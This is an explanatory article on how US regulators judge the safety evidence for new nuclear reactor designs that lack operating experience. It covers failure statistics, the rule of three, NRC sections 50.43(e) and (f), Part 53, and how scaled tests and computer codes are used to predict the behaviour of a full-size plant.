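# Testing requirements for new reactor designs without operating experience

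## Operating experience and what a new reactor design lacks

Before a commercial reactor can run in the United States, its owner must convince a regulator that it is safe enough. For a familiar design, the owner can rely partly on operating experience, the record of how similar plants have performed over decades, including which parts failed and how often. The designer of a new type of reactor has no such record and must instead provide evidence from experiments, calculations checked against experiments, fuel tests, data from earlier projects, and a slow startup of the first unit. How well this evidence can replace an operating record depends on how much such a record proves, and it proves little about the rarest and worst accidents.

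### Fission and decay heat

In fission, a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, most often uranium-235, into two lighter nuclei. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. When each fission leads on average to exactly one more, the chain reaction sustains itself at a constant rate. Engineers call this state criticality, and it is the normal state of a reactor at steady power. Operators adjust the power with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and they stop the chain reaction by inserting the rods fully.

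Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and release heat as they decay. After a long run at steady power, this decay heat starts at about 6.5% of the reactor's previous output. It falls to about 1.5% after an hour, 0.4% after a day and 0.2% after a week. In a large plant whose core produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, the decay heat after a day is still about 12 megawatts, enough to boil away about 5 kilograms of water every second.

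Operators cannot switch off decay heat. If it is not removed, the core can reach dangerous temperatures within hours or days, depending on the type of reactor, and in a water-cooled reactor the fuel can melt. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, fuel melted after the chain reaction had stopped. Much of a plant's safety equipment exists to remove decay heat when normal cooling fails.

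### Reactor types and passive safety

Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily. Most reactors therefore contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. The main reactor types differ in their moderator and their coolant, the fluid that carries heat out of the core.

Most operating nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. In a pressurized-water reactor, the water stays liquid under high pressure and heats a second loop, while in a boiling-water reactor it turns to steam in the core and drives the turbine directly.

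Modern gas-cooled designs send helium through a core of graphite, which acts as the moderator. Helium cannot boil, and the large mass of graphite warms slowly if cooling fails.

Sodium-cooled reactors use liquid sodium as the coolant and have no moderator, so fast neutrons keep the reaction going. Sodium carries heat well at close to atmospheric pressure, but it burns in air and reacts violently with water.

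Molten-salt reactors use a hot liquid salt as the coolant, and many designs dissolve the uranium fuel in the salt. The salt runs at low pressure, but it can corrode metal, and when it contains the fuel it carries radioactive material around the whole circuit.

Many new designs, including water-cooled ones, also depend on passive safety systems, which cool or shut down the reactor by gravity, natural circulation or stored pressure, without pumps or outside power. In natural circulation, fluid heated in the core rises, gives up its heat at a higher point and sinks back. Most older plants instead cool the core in an emergency with motor-driven pumps, powered by diesel generators if the grid fails.

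A passive cooling system has no diesel generator that might fail to start, but its reliability is harder to assess because the forces that drive it are small. Engineers can count how often a pump fails to start, but natural circulation can fail with every part intact because friction or trapped gas makes the flow weaker than the designer calculated. EPRI, the research institute of the electric utilities, lists a general method for judging the reliability of passive systems among its most urgent research topics for advanced reactors.

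### The NRC and the DOE

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. The Department of Energy (DOE) funds reactor development, owns the national laboratories and their test reactors, and can authorize certain reactors without an NRC license. Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The NRC and the Atomic Energy Commission have both reviewed unusual designs. The NRC's *Past Non-Light Water Reactor Activities and Pre-application Safety Evaluation Reports* records these reviews, including early talks on the Next Generation Nuclear Plant that began in 2006 and were suspended in 2013. But the staff have historically judged novel technology one application at a time, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). The NRC's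 statistics on operating plants come from light-water reactors.

### What a fleet's record supplies

The most tangible product of operating a reactor fleet is a set of failure rates. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), prepared for the NRC, compiles the record of US plants, covering 2006 through 2020 for most components. Some of its counts follow.

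| Component and failure | Failures | Demands | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby motor-driven pump fails to start | 227 | 410,593 | 1,800 |
| Emergency diesel generator fails to start | 136 | 61,363 | 450 |
| Standby turbine-driven pump fails to start | 105 | 22,512 | 210 |
| Explosive-operated valve fails to open | 3 | 674 | 220 |

The last two rows show similar rates, but they rest on very different amounts of evidence. Even a mature fleet has little data on some parts, such as explosive-operated valves, which open when a small charge fires and seldom have to operate. Ma and colleagues give a range for each probability, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The top of the range is about twice the bottom for the diesel generators, but more than fifty times the bottom for the explosive-operated valves.

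Analysts use these rates in a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces chains of failures from an initial upset to core damage and multiplies the probabilities along each chain. This lets them estimate the frequency of accidents that have never happened. For example, a tube can rupture in a steam generator, where a pressurized-water reactor passes its heat to the second loop. US plants had three such ruptures in about 1,960 years of reactor operation between 1988 and 2020, and the estimated rate is about one in 560 years. In a hypothetical case where core damage then required only that one standby pump fail to start, with a probability of about 1 in 1,700, the chain would have a frequency of roughly one in a million per year.

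Multiplying individual failure rates to estimate the chance that several parts fail together works only if the failures are independent. One shared cause can disable several supposedly redundant parts at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded most of the backup diesel generators together, and multiplying their individual failure rates would not have predicted that.

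A fleet of operating reactors also provides a record of unexpected events. In 1999, a flood at the Blayais plant in France disabled cooling-water pumps. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape while the operators misread what was happening. After such an event, other plants can look for the same weakness. The NRC's risk models now have separate entries for stuck-open relief valves.

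Engineers also use real events to correct safety analysis codes, the computer programs that calculate how a plant behaves in normal operation and in accidents. Before 1979, accident analysts concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident at Three Mile Island that year involved a small leak that went on for hours, and afterwards researchers put much more work into codes and experiments for small leaks. International teams later compared their codes' results with measurements from the accident, which happened at a scale that no laboratory can reproduce.

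Some of this experience carries over to a new type of reactor. A diesel generator or a circuit breaker may be the same product in a sodium-cooled plant as in a water-cooled one. But an analyst who borrows a failure rate has to check whether the part does the same job, in the same conditions, and fails in the same ways. A pump that moves liquid sodium at 500°C differs from a water pump. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which advocates for new reactors, accepts that experience with large light-water plants may apply less well to new designs, and concludes that regulators will need other ways to decide. In an earlier planning document, the NRC saw no obstacle to basing its regulation of advanced reactors on measured risk "once sufficient operating experience is available", a condition that an unbuilt design cannot meet.

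### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose that a certain accident happens at a constant average rate of *r* per reactor-year, a reactor-year being one reactor running for one year. If accidents are independent of one another, the probability of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is exp(−*rn*). Now suppose that *n* reactor-years have in fact passed without an accident. A high rate would make that clean record unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which it would have had only a 5% chance:

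exp(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

*r* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives it for separate trials instead of continuous time. If each trial has a probability *p* of producing the event, the probability of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

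The bound is not an estimate of the true rate. A reactor with a true rate of one in a million per year would still have a bound of 3 in 10 per year after ten years without an event, because ten years are too few to distinguish an excellent reactor from a mediocre one.

Designers of new plants commonly claim that severe core damage will occur less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. To support that figure by counting alone, they would need 3 ÷ 0.00001, or 300,000 reactor-years without such an accident. By the end of 2024, 653 reactors worldwide had accumulated about 20,200 reactor-years, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025). The IAEA (2026) counted 417 reactors in operation in July 2026, and that many reactors would take about 670 years to accumulate the remaining reactor-years.

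| Record without an accident | Reactor-years | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| One new reactor, 10 years | 10 | 3 in 10 |
| Ten reactors, 10 years | 100 | 3 in 100 |
| Fifty reactors, 40 years | 2,000 | 1 in 670 |
| World total to 2024, had it been clean | 20,200 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Record needed for the claim | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The world's record includes the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. With three accidents, the bound becomes the rate at which there would have been a 5% chance of three or fewer. That rate is about 7.75/*n*, or 1 in 2,600 per year.

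This count combines very different reactors, and owners improved their plants after each accident, so it is fair to question how well it represents today's plants. But excluding the years with accidents also removes the reactor-years accumulated in them. A count that starts in 2012, after Fukushima, contains no such accident but only some 5,200 reactor-years, and the bound is about 1 in 1,700, worse than before. The record also comes largely from older designs. The IAEA reports that about two-thirds of the reactors in operation at the end of 2024 had run for more than 30 years.

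Even for familiar plants, analysts get past this limit by using metallurgy and expert opinion to estimate the rates of the rarest accidents. The NRC's own figures for the break of a large coolant pipe, one of the classic accidents in a pressurized-water reactor, are an example. US plants had no such breaks in 1,096.5 years of reactor operation from 2003 through 2020, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 365 per year. The average rate that Ma and colleagues list is about 1 in 170,000 per year. Most of the difference comes from an NRC study that gathered expert judgments on how pipes crack and break. For a rupture of the reactor vessel itself, Ma and colleagues take the rate from a report from the Atomic Energy Commission era.

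There is a good statistical case for doing this. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compare the rule of three with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior (a statement of what is plausible before the data come in) and update it with the data. To stay neutral, some analysts choose a prior meant to carry no information, but different priors of this kind give conflicting answers when the count is zero. For example, US boiling-water reactors had no feedwater pipe breaks in about 989 years of operation. The standard prior that Ma and colleagues use treats this as if half a break had occurred, which gives an average rate of about 1 in 2,000 per year. A prior that makes all rates equally likely would double that estimate, and the plants' history gives no reason to prefer either prior.

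Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend priors that contain real knowledge of the subject. They add that deliberate caution can backfire. An inflated figure for one hazard, for example, can draw effort away from a worse one. Their advice suits reactors well, but an informative prior is only as good as the knowledge behind it. Decades of inspections can inform a prior for a steel pipe in a water-cooled plant, but there is much less to draw on for a pipe full of molten salt.

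A new design starts at *n* = 0, where the formula gives no bound. For new safety features, US law accepts evidence from analysis and test programs as well as from experience. The designer can study single phenomena in separate-effects tests, study scaled models of the whole system in integral tests, and calculate the rest. Because there is no operating fleet to reveal mistakes, the written reasons for each design choice matter more than they would for a familiar plant. A committee that advises the NRC has complained that some applicants change or even delete principal design criteria, the basic requirements that a plant's safety equipment must meet, without enough technical justification. The committee warned that this weakens the layers of protection and makes an accident more likely when a design has little data or operating experience behind it.

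## What the US licensing rules require of a new design

The main US rule on evidence for new reactor designs is section 50.43(e) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. An applicant can satisfy it by showing through analysis, tests and experience that the safety features work, or by testing a prototype plant. The rule sets no numerical criteria, so the NRC must judge how much evidence is enough. It does not apply to construction permits, so a company can start building before it has finished proving that its design is safe. In October 2026 the NRC added section 50.43(f), which lets applicants draw on reactors that the DOE or the military has already authorized and tested.

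### Which designs the rule covers

The US regulation *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications* (eCFR) applies the rule to commercial designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors licensed before 1997, or that use "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" to perform their safety functions. An inherent means is a physical property of the reactor, such as the chain reaction's tendency to slow as the fuel gets hotter.

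The rule covers sodium-cooled reactors because of their coolant, and new water-cooled plants if they use gravity or natural circulation in place of emergency pumps. It does not apply to research and test reactors, which need a different class of license.

### What the applicant must show

An applicant that does not test a prototype must show three things:

1. Each safety feature performs as it should.
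2. The effects of the safety features on one another are acceptable.
3. Enough data exist on the safety features to assess the safety analysis codes over a sufficient range of normal operation, transients (temporary upsets, such as the loss of a pump) and specified accidents.

If a plant cools its core after an accident with water from an elevated tank, the applicant must show that the water reaches the core quickly enough. It must also show that other safety equipment does not interfere, for example by leaving gas in the pipes that slows the flow. The applicant needs measurements of such flows, under conditions like those of the accident, to compare with its computer code's predictions.

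The applicant may use analysis, tests, experience or any combination of them to show that the features work and do not interfere with one another. In principle, analysis alone could be enough to show both. But the analysis relies on a computer code, and the applicant must have data to assess that code. The data can come from old tests or measurements at other plants instead of new experiments, if they cover the right features and conditions.

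The data must also cover "equilibrium core conditions". A new reactor starts with fresh fuel. As its operators replace part of the fuel at intervals, or continuously in some designs, the core settles into a stable mix of fresh and used fuel, usually over years. Used fuel contains fission products and plutonium, which change how the chain reaction responds to temperature and how much decay heat the core produces. Measurements from a fresh core could therefore miss the conditions in which the plant will operate for most of its life.

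### What the rule leaves to judgment

Much of the rule depends on the words "sufficient", "appropriate" and "acceptable". It sets no minimum number of tests, minimum size for a test facility, limit on the error of a code or required level of statistical confidence, so two reviewers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the range was sufficient.

This flexibility is justified because a test program that suits a water-cooled reactor may make no sense for one with fuel dissolved in salt, and a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. However, a designer cannot tell from the rule alone when to stop testing, and has to find out from the NRC's staff or from earlier cases.

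The "specified accident sequences" that the data must cover are those the applicant and the NRC have identified. Nobody can collect data for an accident they have not thought of. Before Three Mile Island, analysts had thought of small leaks but paid them little attention.

### Testing a prototype plant

The alternative is "acceptable testing" of a prototype plant over the same range of conditions, again including an equilibrium core. NRC rules define a prototype plant as a reactor used to test design features that is similar to the first or standard plant in all features and size, so a small test reactor does not qualify. A prototype may have additional safety features to protect the public and the staff during the tests.

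A prototype has to run before the evidence for its design is complete, so the NRC can impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features and operation. For instance, the NRC could require a remote site or limit the reactor's power until certain tests have succeeded.

A prototype avoids most of the doubt about whether results from a small model apply to a large plant. But someone has to pay for a full-size reactor before the standard design is approved, and then run it until it reaches an equilibrium core. Even then, operators can deliberately cause only some accidents in a real plant. For example, they can stop the pumps, but they would not break a large coolant pipe.

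### What can wait until after construction begins

Section 50.43(e) names the approvals to which it applies, and construction permits are not among them.

| Approval | What it allows | Does 50.43(e) apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Building a plant | No |
| Operating license | Running a plant built under a permit | Yes |
| Combined license | Building a plant and, after further checks, running it | Yes, before construction |
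| Design certification | Use of a standard design in later applications | Yes |
| Standard design approval | Use of a design, or a major part of one, that the NRC's staff has approved | Yes |
| Manufacturing license | Building reactors in a factory | Yes |

Under a separate rule, section 50.35, an applicant for a construction permit must describe the proposed design, including the main design criteria and the major safety features. The applicant can leave further technical information for the operating license if that information can reasonably wait. If a safety feature still needs research and development, the applicant must identify the feature and commit to a program reasonably designed to resolve the open questions.

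To issue the permit, the NRC must have reasonable assurance that the open questions will be answered by the time construction is due to finish, and that the company can build and run the plant at that site without undue risk to the public. But the permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that approval and the NRC grants it. The US Supreme Court upheld this order of events in 1961, in a case about the Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan.

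The NRC used this two-step route for advanced reactors in 2026. In March it issued a construction permit for Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, where TerraPower plans to build a sodium-cooled reactor called Natrium (Beyond Nuclear and NIRS, 2026). By November 10 it had also issued one for the Long Mott plant in Texas, which will use X-energy's helium-cooled Xe-100 reactor (Headwaters Wire, 2026). Both plants still need operating licenses, and their owners must meet section 50.43(e) to get them.

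For each permit, the NRC accepted a preliminary design and a plan for settling the open questions. Neither permit is therefore a finding that the reactor's safety features have passed their tests.

This arrangement lets a developer test components and build at the same time, which matters when a fuel or materials test takes years. The developer carries the financial risk, because a bad result could mean rebuilding part of the plant. The regulator also faces a risk, because refusing a license to a finished plant that cost billions of dollars is harder than refusing one to a set of drawings, even though the law allows both.

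### How the rule developed

The three showings and the prototype option date from 1989, when the NRC created Part 52, a set of rules that allowed it to certify standard designs and issue combined licenses. These provisions originally applied only to design certifications. The NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) revised Part 52, moved the provisions to section 50.43(e), and extended them to the other approvals in the table. A new design then had to meet the same requirements whether its owner chose a combined license or the older two-step route.

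The NRC amended the section again in 2024 as part of a package of corrections to grammar, punctuation, references and terms. NRC's *Miscellaneous Corrections* (2024) describes the changes as non-substantive.

A larger change came with Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026. It is the first NRC licensing route specifically for advanced reactors (Marshall and Camacho, 2026, *NRC approves new regulatory pathway for next-generation reactors*). Part 53's counterpart to 50.43(e) is section 53.440(a)(1) (eCFR, *Design requirements*). The applicant must use analysis, tests, prototype testing, operating experience or a combination of these to show that the plant's safety features work as intended, and must consider how the features affect one another.

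Section 50.43(e) applies only to designs that are new in some respect, whereas Part 53 requires the demonstration for every design feature that the plant needs to handle the accidents and upsets in its safety analysis. Part 53 also ties the demonstration to functional design criteria. These criteria set a target for each feature, such as how much heat a cooling system must remove, so reviewers have something more specific to check than whether "performance" is adequate.

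Part 53 treats prototype testing as one of several kinds of evidence, so an applicant can combine a few prototype tests with analysis. By contrast, Section 50.43(e) makes a full prototype program an alternative to the three showings. Part 53 also requires the demonstration to cover the conditions the features will face over the plant's lifetime. The same section of Part 53 requires designers to qualify the materials of safety equipment for their service conditions and to evaluate aging, fatigue, chemical attack and radiation damage. These materials requirements matter for a reactor whose metal parts will sit in hot salt for decades.

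Section 53.440(a)(1) does not repeat the requirement for data to assess the codes. The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 covered that subject in a separate section on safety analysis.

### Executive Order 14300 and section 50.43(f)

The DOE and the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) can both authorize reactors for government purposes (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2025). A developer might run a reactor under DOE authorization and later want to sell the same design commercially.

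President Trump addressed this case in Executive Order 14300, signed on May 23, 2025. He told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that either department had tested and that had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". Under the order, the NRC should review only the risks from the new commercial use, not those that the testing department had already addressed. Trump's orders that month also gave the NRC 18 months to finish approvals of new designs, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026).

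The NRC (2026) proposal, published on April 2, would have added a third option to section 50.43(e), next to the three showings and the prototype. An application would have qualified if it included "consideration of relevant information" from a design that the DOE or the military had authorized and that had worked safely in tests. The applicant would also have had to identify how "attributes of the authorization" satisfied NRC regulations. Because "or" joined the options, a literal reader could conclude that an applicant with a DOE authorization no longer had to make the three showings.

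In the final rule of October 22, the NRC instead put the new option in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f), and treated the earlier authorization as a way to make the demonstration that 50.43(e) requires. An applicant can use analyses, test data and other information from the earlier project, but must identify how that work satisfies NRC regulations, including 50.43(e). The applicant must also show that the commercial plant meets NRC requirements wherever the design, functions, site, hazards or safety analysis assumptions have changed. The NRC made a parallel change to section 53.440(a)(1).

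Suppose a company has run a small reactor at a DOE site in the desert and wants to build a copy beside a river near a city. Its measurements of how the core responds to temperature could apply to the copy with little further justification, but the company would need a new analysis of floods and earthquakes, and probably new emergency plans.

The NRC does not expect to repeat a technical review that covered the same issues. But the regulation, as quoted in *The NRC Will Stop Re-Testing Reactors the Government Already Ran* (Gayed, 2026), governs what an applicant "may include" and does not tell the NRC to look only at new risks. The agency also softened its description of the order between April and October. The April notice used the order's own wording, under which reviews of tested designs "shall focus solely" on the new risks, but in the October notice they "should" do so.

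The rule took effect on November 25, 2026, according to Gayed. Two days earlier, the NRC issued guidance for applicants on how its requirements in some basic areas of reactor safety relate to work under a DOE or military authorization. Headwaters Wire reports that the guidance is voluntary and does not cover every requirement. A draft allowed the use of earlier authorizations for whole designs or major portions of them, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026).

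### Arguments over the new rule

The NRC received 136 comment submissions on the proposal, according to its press release, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Supporters, including NRC Chairman Ho Nieh, hoped that the rule would reduce duplicated work. Nieh said in April that developers would not have to start again if another agency had done "the heavy lifting", though the NRC would still "make and own its decisions". Nuclear News' *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) reported that 12 NRC employees were working inside the DOE's pilot program for new reactors, so the agency may already know some of the designs well. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, said that how clear the new route was in practice would depend on the NRC's guidance.

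The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized* (2026) conditionally supported the rule. The alliance asked the NRC to state in the rule that an earlier authorization can inform the NRC's own safety finding but cannot replace it. It wanted applicants to map the earlier work onto NRC requirements, identify any gaps and differences in assumptions, and publish a traceable explanation in their final safety reports. It also pointed out that the DOE's reviews may not fully cover matters such as decommissioning, and asked how the rule would apply to construction permits as opposed to operating licenses.

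Beyond Nuclear and NIRS, joined by eleven other groups, asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it replaced the Atomic Energy Act's standard of "adequate protection" of public health and safety with an undefined notion of "safe". They also argued that it let applicants substitute another agency's approval for the specific showings in 50.43(e), and that the NRC would accept findings it had not checked.

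These objections are weaker against the final rule. Applicants must still satisfy 50.43(e), and the word "safely" now helps to determine which reactors can supply evidence, while the standard for a license stays the same. But the complaint about vagueness still has some merit, because the wording that Gayed quotes sets no minimum amount of testing before a reactor counts as having shown that it can "function safely". The five reactors that started up under DOE authorization between June and August 2026 ran at zero or low power in those tests. Engineers can use such a run to check predictions of the chain reaction, but it produces little decay heat and provides almost no information about an equilibrium core.

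The groups also argue more broadly that reactors in the DOE's pilot program need NRC licenses, not just DOE authorization. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gives the NRC authority over demonstration reactors run "for the purpose of demonstrating the suitability for commercial application", and the DOE has described the program as a way to "fast-track commercial licensing". The groups add that earlier DOE-funded commercial demonstrations, including Kemmerer, went through the NRC. The October rule takes the DOE's authorizations as given and does not settle this question.

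Others worry about the quality of evidence from the two departments. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Reuters that the NRC's procedures are "far more rigorous and transparent" than the departments'. Tim Judson of NIRS argued, in a statement by Beyond Nuclear and NIRS (2026), that the military routinely exposes its personnel to dangers that the law is supposed to protect civilians from. The evidence may be good anyway, since a temperature reading does not depend on which agency authorized the reactor. But agencies can differ on whether a risk is acceptable, so the NRC can rely on the departments' measurements with less risk than on their conclusions. Nieh has said that the NRC's reviews could be stricter on natural hazards and on the consequences of severe accidents.

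### Proposed changes still pending

On May 1, 2026, the NRC proposed Part 57, which would add more licensing rules for microreactors and other reactors with comparable risks. The proposal includes a provision similar to 50.43(f). Part 57 was still a proposal when the NRC finalized the October rule.

Part 57 would change when applicants must prove their designs. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), applicants would need a final design before they could start construction. The alliance objects that the final design of a novel reactor often depends on test results, the regulator's reactions and lessons from manufacturing. A developer would have to commit to details too early or delay its application, so the alliance wants a separate construction permit for first-of-a-kind plants. Its argument is reasonable from the developer's side, but a permit would bring back the problem of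 judging a design after much of the money to build it has been spent.

In comments on the California Attorney General's website, a group of states opposes another part of the proposal, which would exempt a whole class of "untested, commercially unproved reactor technologies" from environmental review.

The NRC proposed a much wider overhaul of its licensing rules in mid-2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called the 553-page proposal possibly the most consequential in a generation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* described it as another step in carrying out Trump's order. The overhaul was not yet in force on October 22, when the NRC described the rule on DOE and military reactors as the first major change to its reactor regulations finalized under the order.

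## How scaled tests and computer codes predict a full-size plant

Section 50.43(e) requires enough data to assess an applicant's safety analysis codes, but it does not specify how to gather the data or judge the codes. The NRC staff's Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, sets out a method. When the NRC (2003) invited comments on a draft, it described the method as one its staff would accept, so an applicant may use another method but must justify it. The NRC published the final guide in December 2005, and its *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) lists what its reviewers should check.

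Industry representatives objected to the burden of the full process, and the NRC staff agreed to a graded approach, which an agency advisory committee supported. Under this approach, a small change to an established method needs less evidence. A new type of reactor benefits little, because novelty is one of the reasons for requiring the full process.

Engineers cannot deliberately cause the worst accidents in a real plant, so they run experiments in smaller facilities. They use the measurements to develop and check a computer code, which then calculates the accident at full size. The prediction for the plant is always a calculation, and the experiments are evidence for trusting it.

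### Choosing the accident and ranking the phenomena

The analysis starts with a particular accident in a particular plant, such as a small pipe break in a water-cooled reactor with passive cooling. Engineers then choose a figure of merit, the quantity they will compare with a safety limit. For a loss of coolant, they usually choose the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. NRC rules for light-water reactors limit this temperature to 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C.

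Next, a panel of experts lists the physical phenomena that occur during the accident. The experts rank each one by its effect on the figure of merit and by how well engineers understand it. The result is a phenomena identification and ranking table, or PIRT. A few lines of an invented PIRT, for a plant that cools its core with water from an elevated tank, might look like this:

| Phenomenon | Importance | State of knowledge | Response |
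|---|---|---|---|
| Friction in the pipe from the tank | High | Good | Use existing measurements |
| Steam carrying water out of the system through open valves | High | Poor | Run new tests |
| Heat stored in the vessel's steel walls | Medium | Good | Use a standard model |
| Heat loss from the tank | Low | Good | Use a simple model |

The NRC expects an accurate model and a detailed assessment for a phenomenon ranked as important, and accepts a cruder model for a minor one. It also wants a separate description of each class of accident, because a phenomenon that decides the outcome of one accident may hardly matter in another.

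Even a change of size can alter the ranking. When Westinghouse enlarged its AP600 design into the AP1000, its experts produced a very similar PIRT, but one phenomenon became potentially more important: late in a small-break accident, steam can drag water out of the system through the hot leg, the pipe that carries hot water away from the reactor vessel. Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001) therefore gave that part of the accident particular attention.

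### Separate-effects and integral tests

Engineers study important but poorly understood phenomena in separate-effects tests. They might blow steam through a single pipe and measure how much water the steam carries along. Because the test facility models only one part of the plant, it can often be full size or nearly so, with instruments exactly where the phenomenon occurs. But engineers have to set the boundary conditions, such as the flow into the pipe, which the rest of the plant would determine in a real accident. Most of these tests also hold conditions steady, whereas conditions in an accident keep changing.

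An integral test uses a scaled model of the whole cooling system. When a valve opens, the pressure falls, some water boils, the water level in the core changes, and the tank starts to drain. Each event affects the others. Most integral facilities use electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. The heaters store less heat than fuel does, so operators vary the electric power to imitate the heat that fuel would release.

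*OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling* (Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues, 2023) compares separate-effects and integral test facilities. Integral tests show interactions that a test of one component would miss, but they usually have fewer instruments for each phenomenon, and every integral facility is smaller than the plant in volume. The NRC requires separate-effects tests to show whether each model in the code is adequate and how uncertain it is, and integral tests to show whether the code predicts the interactions correctly.

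Passive plants make integral tests harder to design. For many older plants, engineers could test the reactor's cooling system and the containment, the strong building around it, largely separately. In some passive plants, steam escapes into the containment, condenses there and flows back to the core, so a test has to reproduce the cooling system and the containment together.

### How scaling works

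A small test facility is useful only if engineers can scale its results to the full-size plant. To do this, they first rewrite the equation that governs a process in dimensionless form, using ratios in place of quantities measured in units such as meters and seconds.

Take a tank that drains by gravity into a vessel at the same pressure. If *L* is the height of the water above the outlet, it falls at the rate

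*A* d*L*/d*t* = −*a* √(2*gL*/(1 + *F*))

Here *A* is the cross-sectional area of the tank, *a* is that of the outlet pipe, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *F* represents friction and other losses in the pipe. In a lecture on the AP600's safety systems, Reyes (2007), in *AP600 and AP1000 Passive Safety System Design & Testing in APEX*, expresses the level as a fraction of its starting height, *L*⁺ = *L*/*L*₀. Reyes also measures time in units of *τ*, the time in which the tank would empty if the initial flow continued, so that *t*⁺ = *t*/*τ*. The equation becomes

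d*L*⁺/d*t*⁺ = −√*L*⁺

and its solution is

*L*⁺ = (1 − *t*⁺/2)²

The areas, the height and the friction have all dropped out. Any tank that fits these assumptions follows the same curve and runs dry at *t*⁺ = 2. An engineer can measure the curve in a small tank and apply it to a large one by changing the unit of time, which is

*τ* = *AL*₀/(*av*₀), where *v*₀ = √(2*gL*₀/(1 + *F*))

Suppose the model tank has a quarter of the height but the same ratio of areas and the same losses. Its initial velocity *v*₀ is then √(1/4), or half, that of the full-size tank. The water level has a quarter of the distance to fall and falls at half the speed, so the tank empties in half the time. For example, water would initially leave a tank 8 meters deep, with 1,000 times the area of its outlet and *F* = 3, at about 6.3 meters per second, and the tank would empty in 43 minutes. With a depth of 2 meters, the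 initial velocity would be 3.1 meters per second and the tank would empty in 21 minutes.

The same reasoning applies to other flows that gravity drives. Engineers often express it through the Froude number, which compares a fluid's inertia with the pull of gravity:

Fr = *v*/√(*gL*)

Halving the velocity and quartering the height leaves the Froude number unchanged. In a horizontal pipe, where the relevant length is the pipe's diameter, the Froude number also helps determine whether steam and water separate into layers.

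Once the designers have chosen the height, other quantities follow. Reyes gives the ratios for two facilities that tested the AP600 design, APEX at a quarter of the plant's height and SPES-2 at full height:

| Quantity, relative to the plant | Quarter height | Full height |
|---|---|---|
| Flow area | 1/48 | 1/395 |
| Volume | 1/192 | 1/395 |
| Fluid velocity | 1/2 | 1 |
| Duration of events | 1/2 | 1 |
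| Mass flow | 1/96 | 1/395 |
| Heating power | 1/96 | 1/395 |

The quarter-height facility has 1/192 of the plant's volume but 1/96 of its power. Events take half as long there as in the plant, so the facility's heaters must supply the same energy to each kilogram of water in half the time.

A whole reactor has many such ratios, and designers need a way to decide which to match. In top-down scaling, they write the mass, momentum and energy balances for the system or a large part of it. For each process, they divide the time the fluid takes to pass through by the time the process takes to change the fluid's condition noticeably. If water passes through in 100 seconds and heat leaking through the walls would take 10,000 seconds to cool it noticeably, the ratio is 0.01 and the leak hardly matters. If the core can heat the water noticeably in 50 seconds, the ratio is 2, and the test facility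 has to match that ratio.

Bottom-up scaling deals with local phenomena that the PIRT ranks as important, such as the flow through a break or steam holding back water that should run down into the core. Each phenomenon has its own dimensionless numbers, and matching these between the test and the plant can conflict with matching the behavior of the whole system. Designers using three-level scaling, a standard method, give priority to the local phenomenon when this happens.

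### Why every facility distorts something

No facility can match all the ratios at once. Differences in behavior caused by the facility's size, pressure or shape are called scaling distortions. For example, a facility with the plant's full height and 1/48 of its volume would have a vessel about one-seventh the diameter of the plant's, with about seven times as much wall for each liter of water. The walls would therefore store and lose too much heat. Designers partly compensate by adding insulation, putting heating coils around the pipes or changing the power curve for the core heaters.

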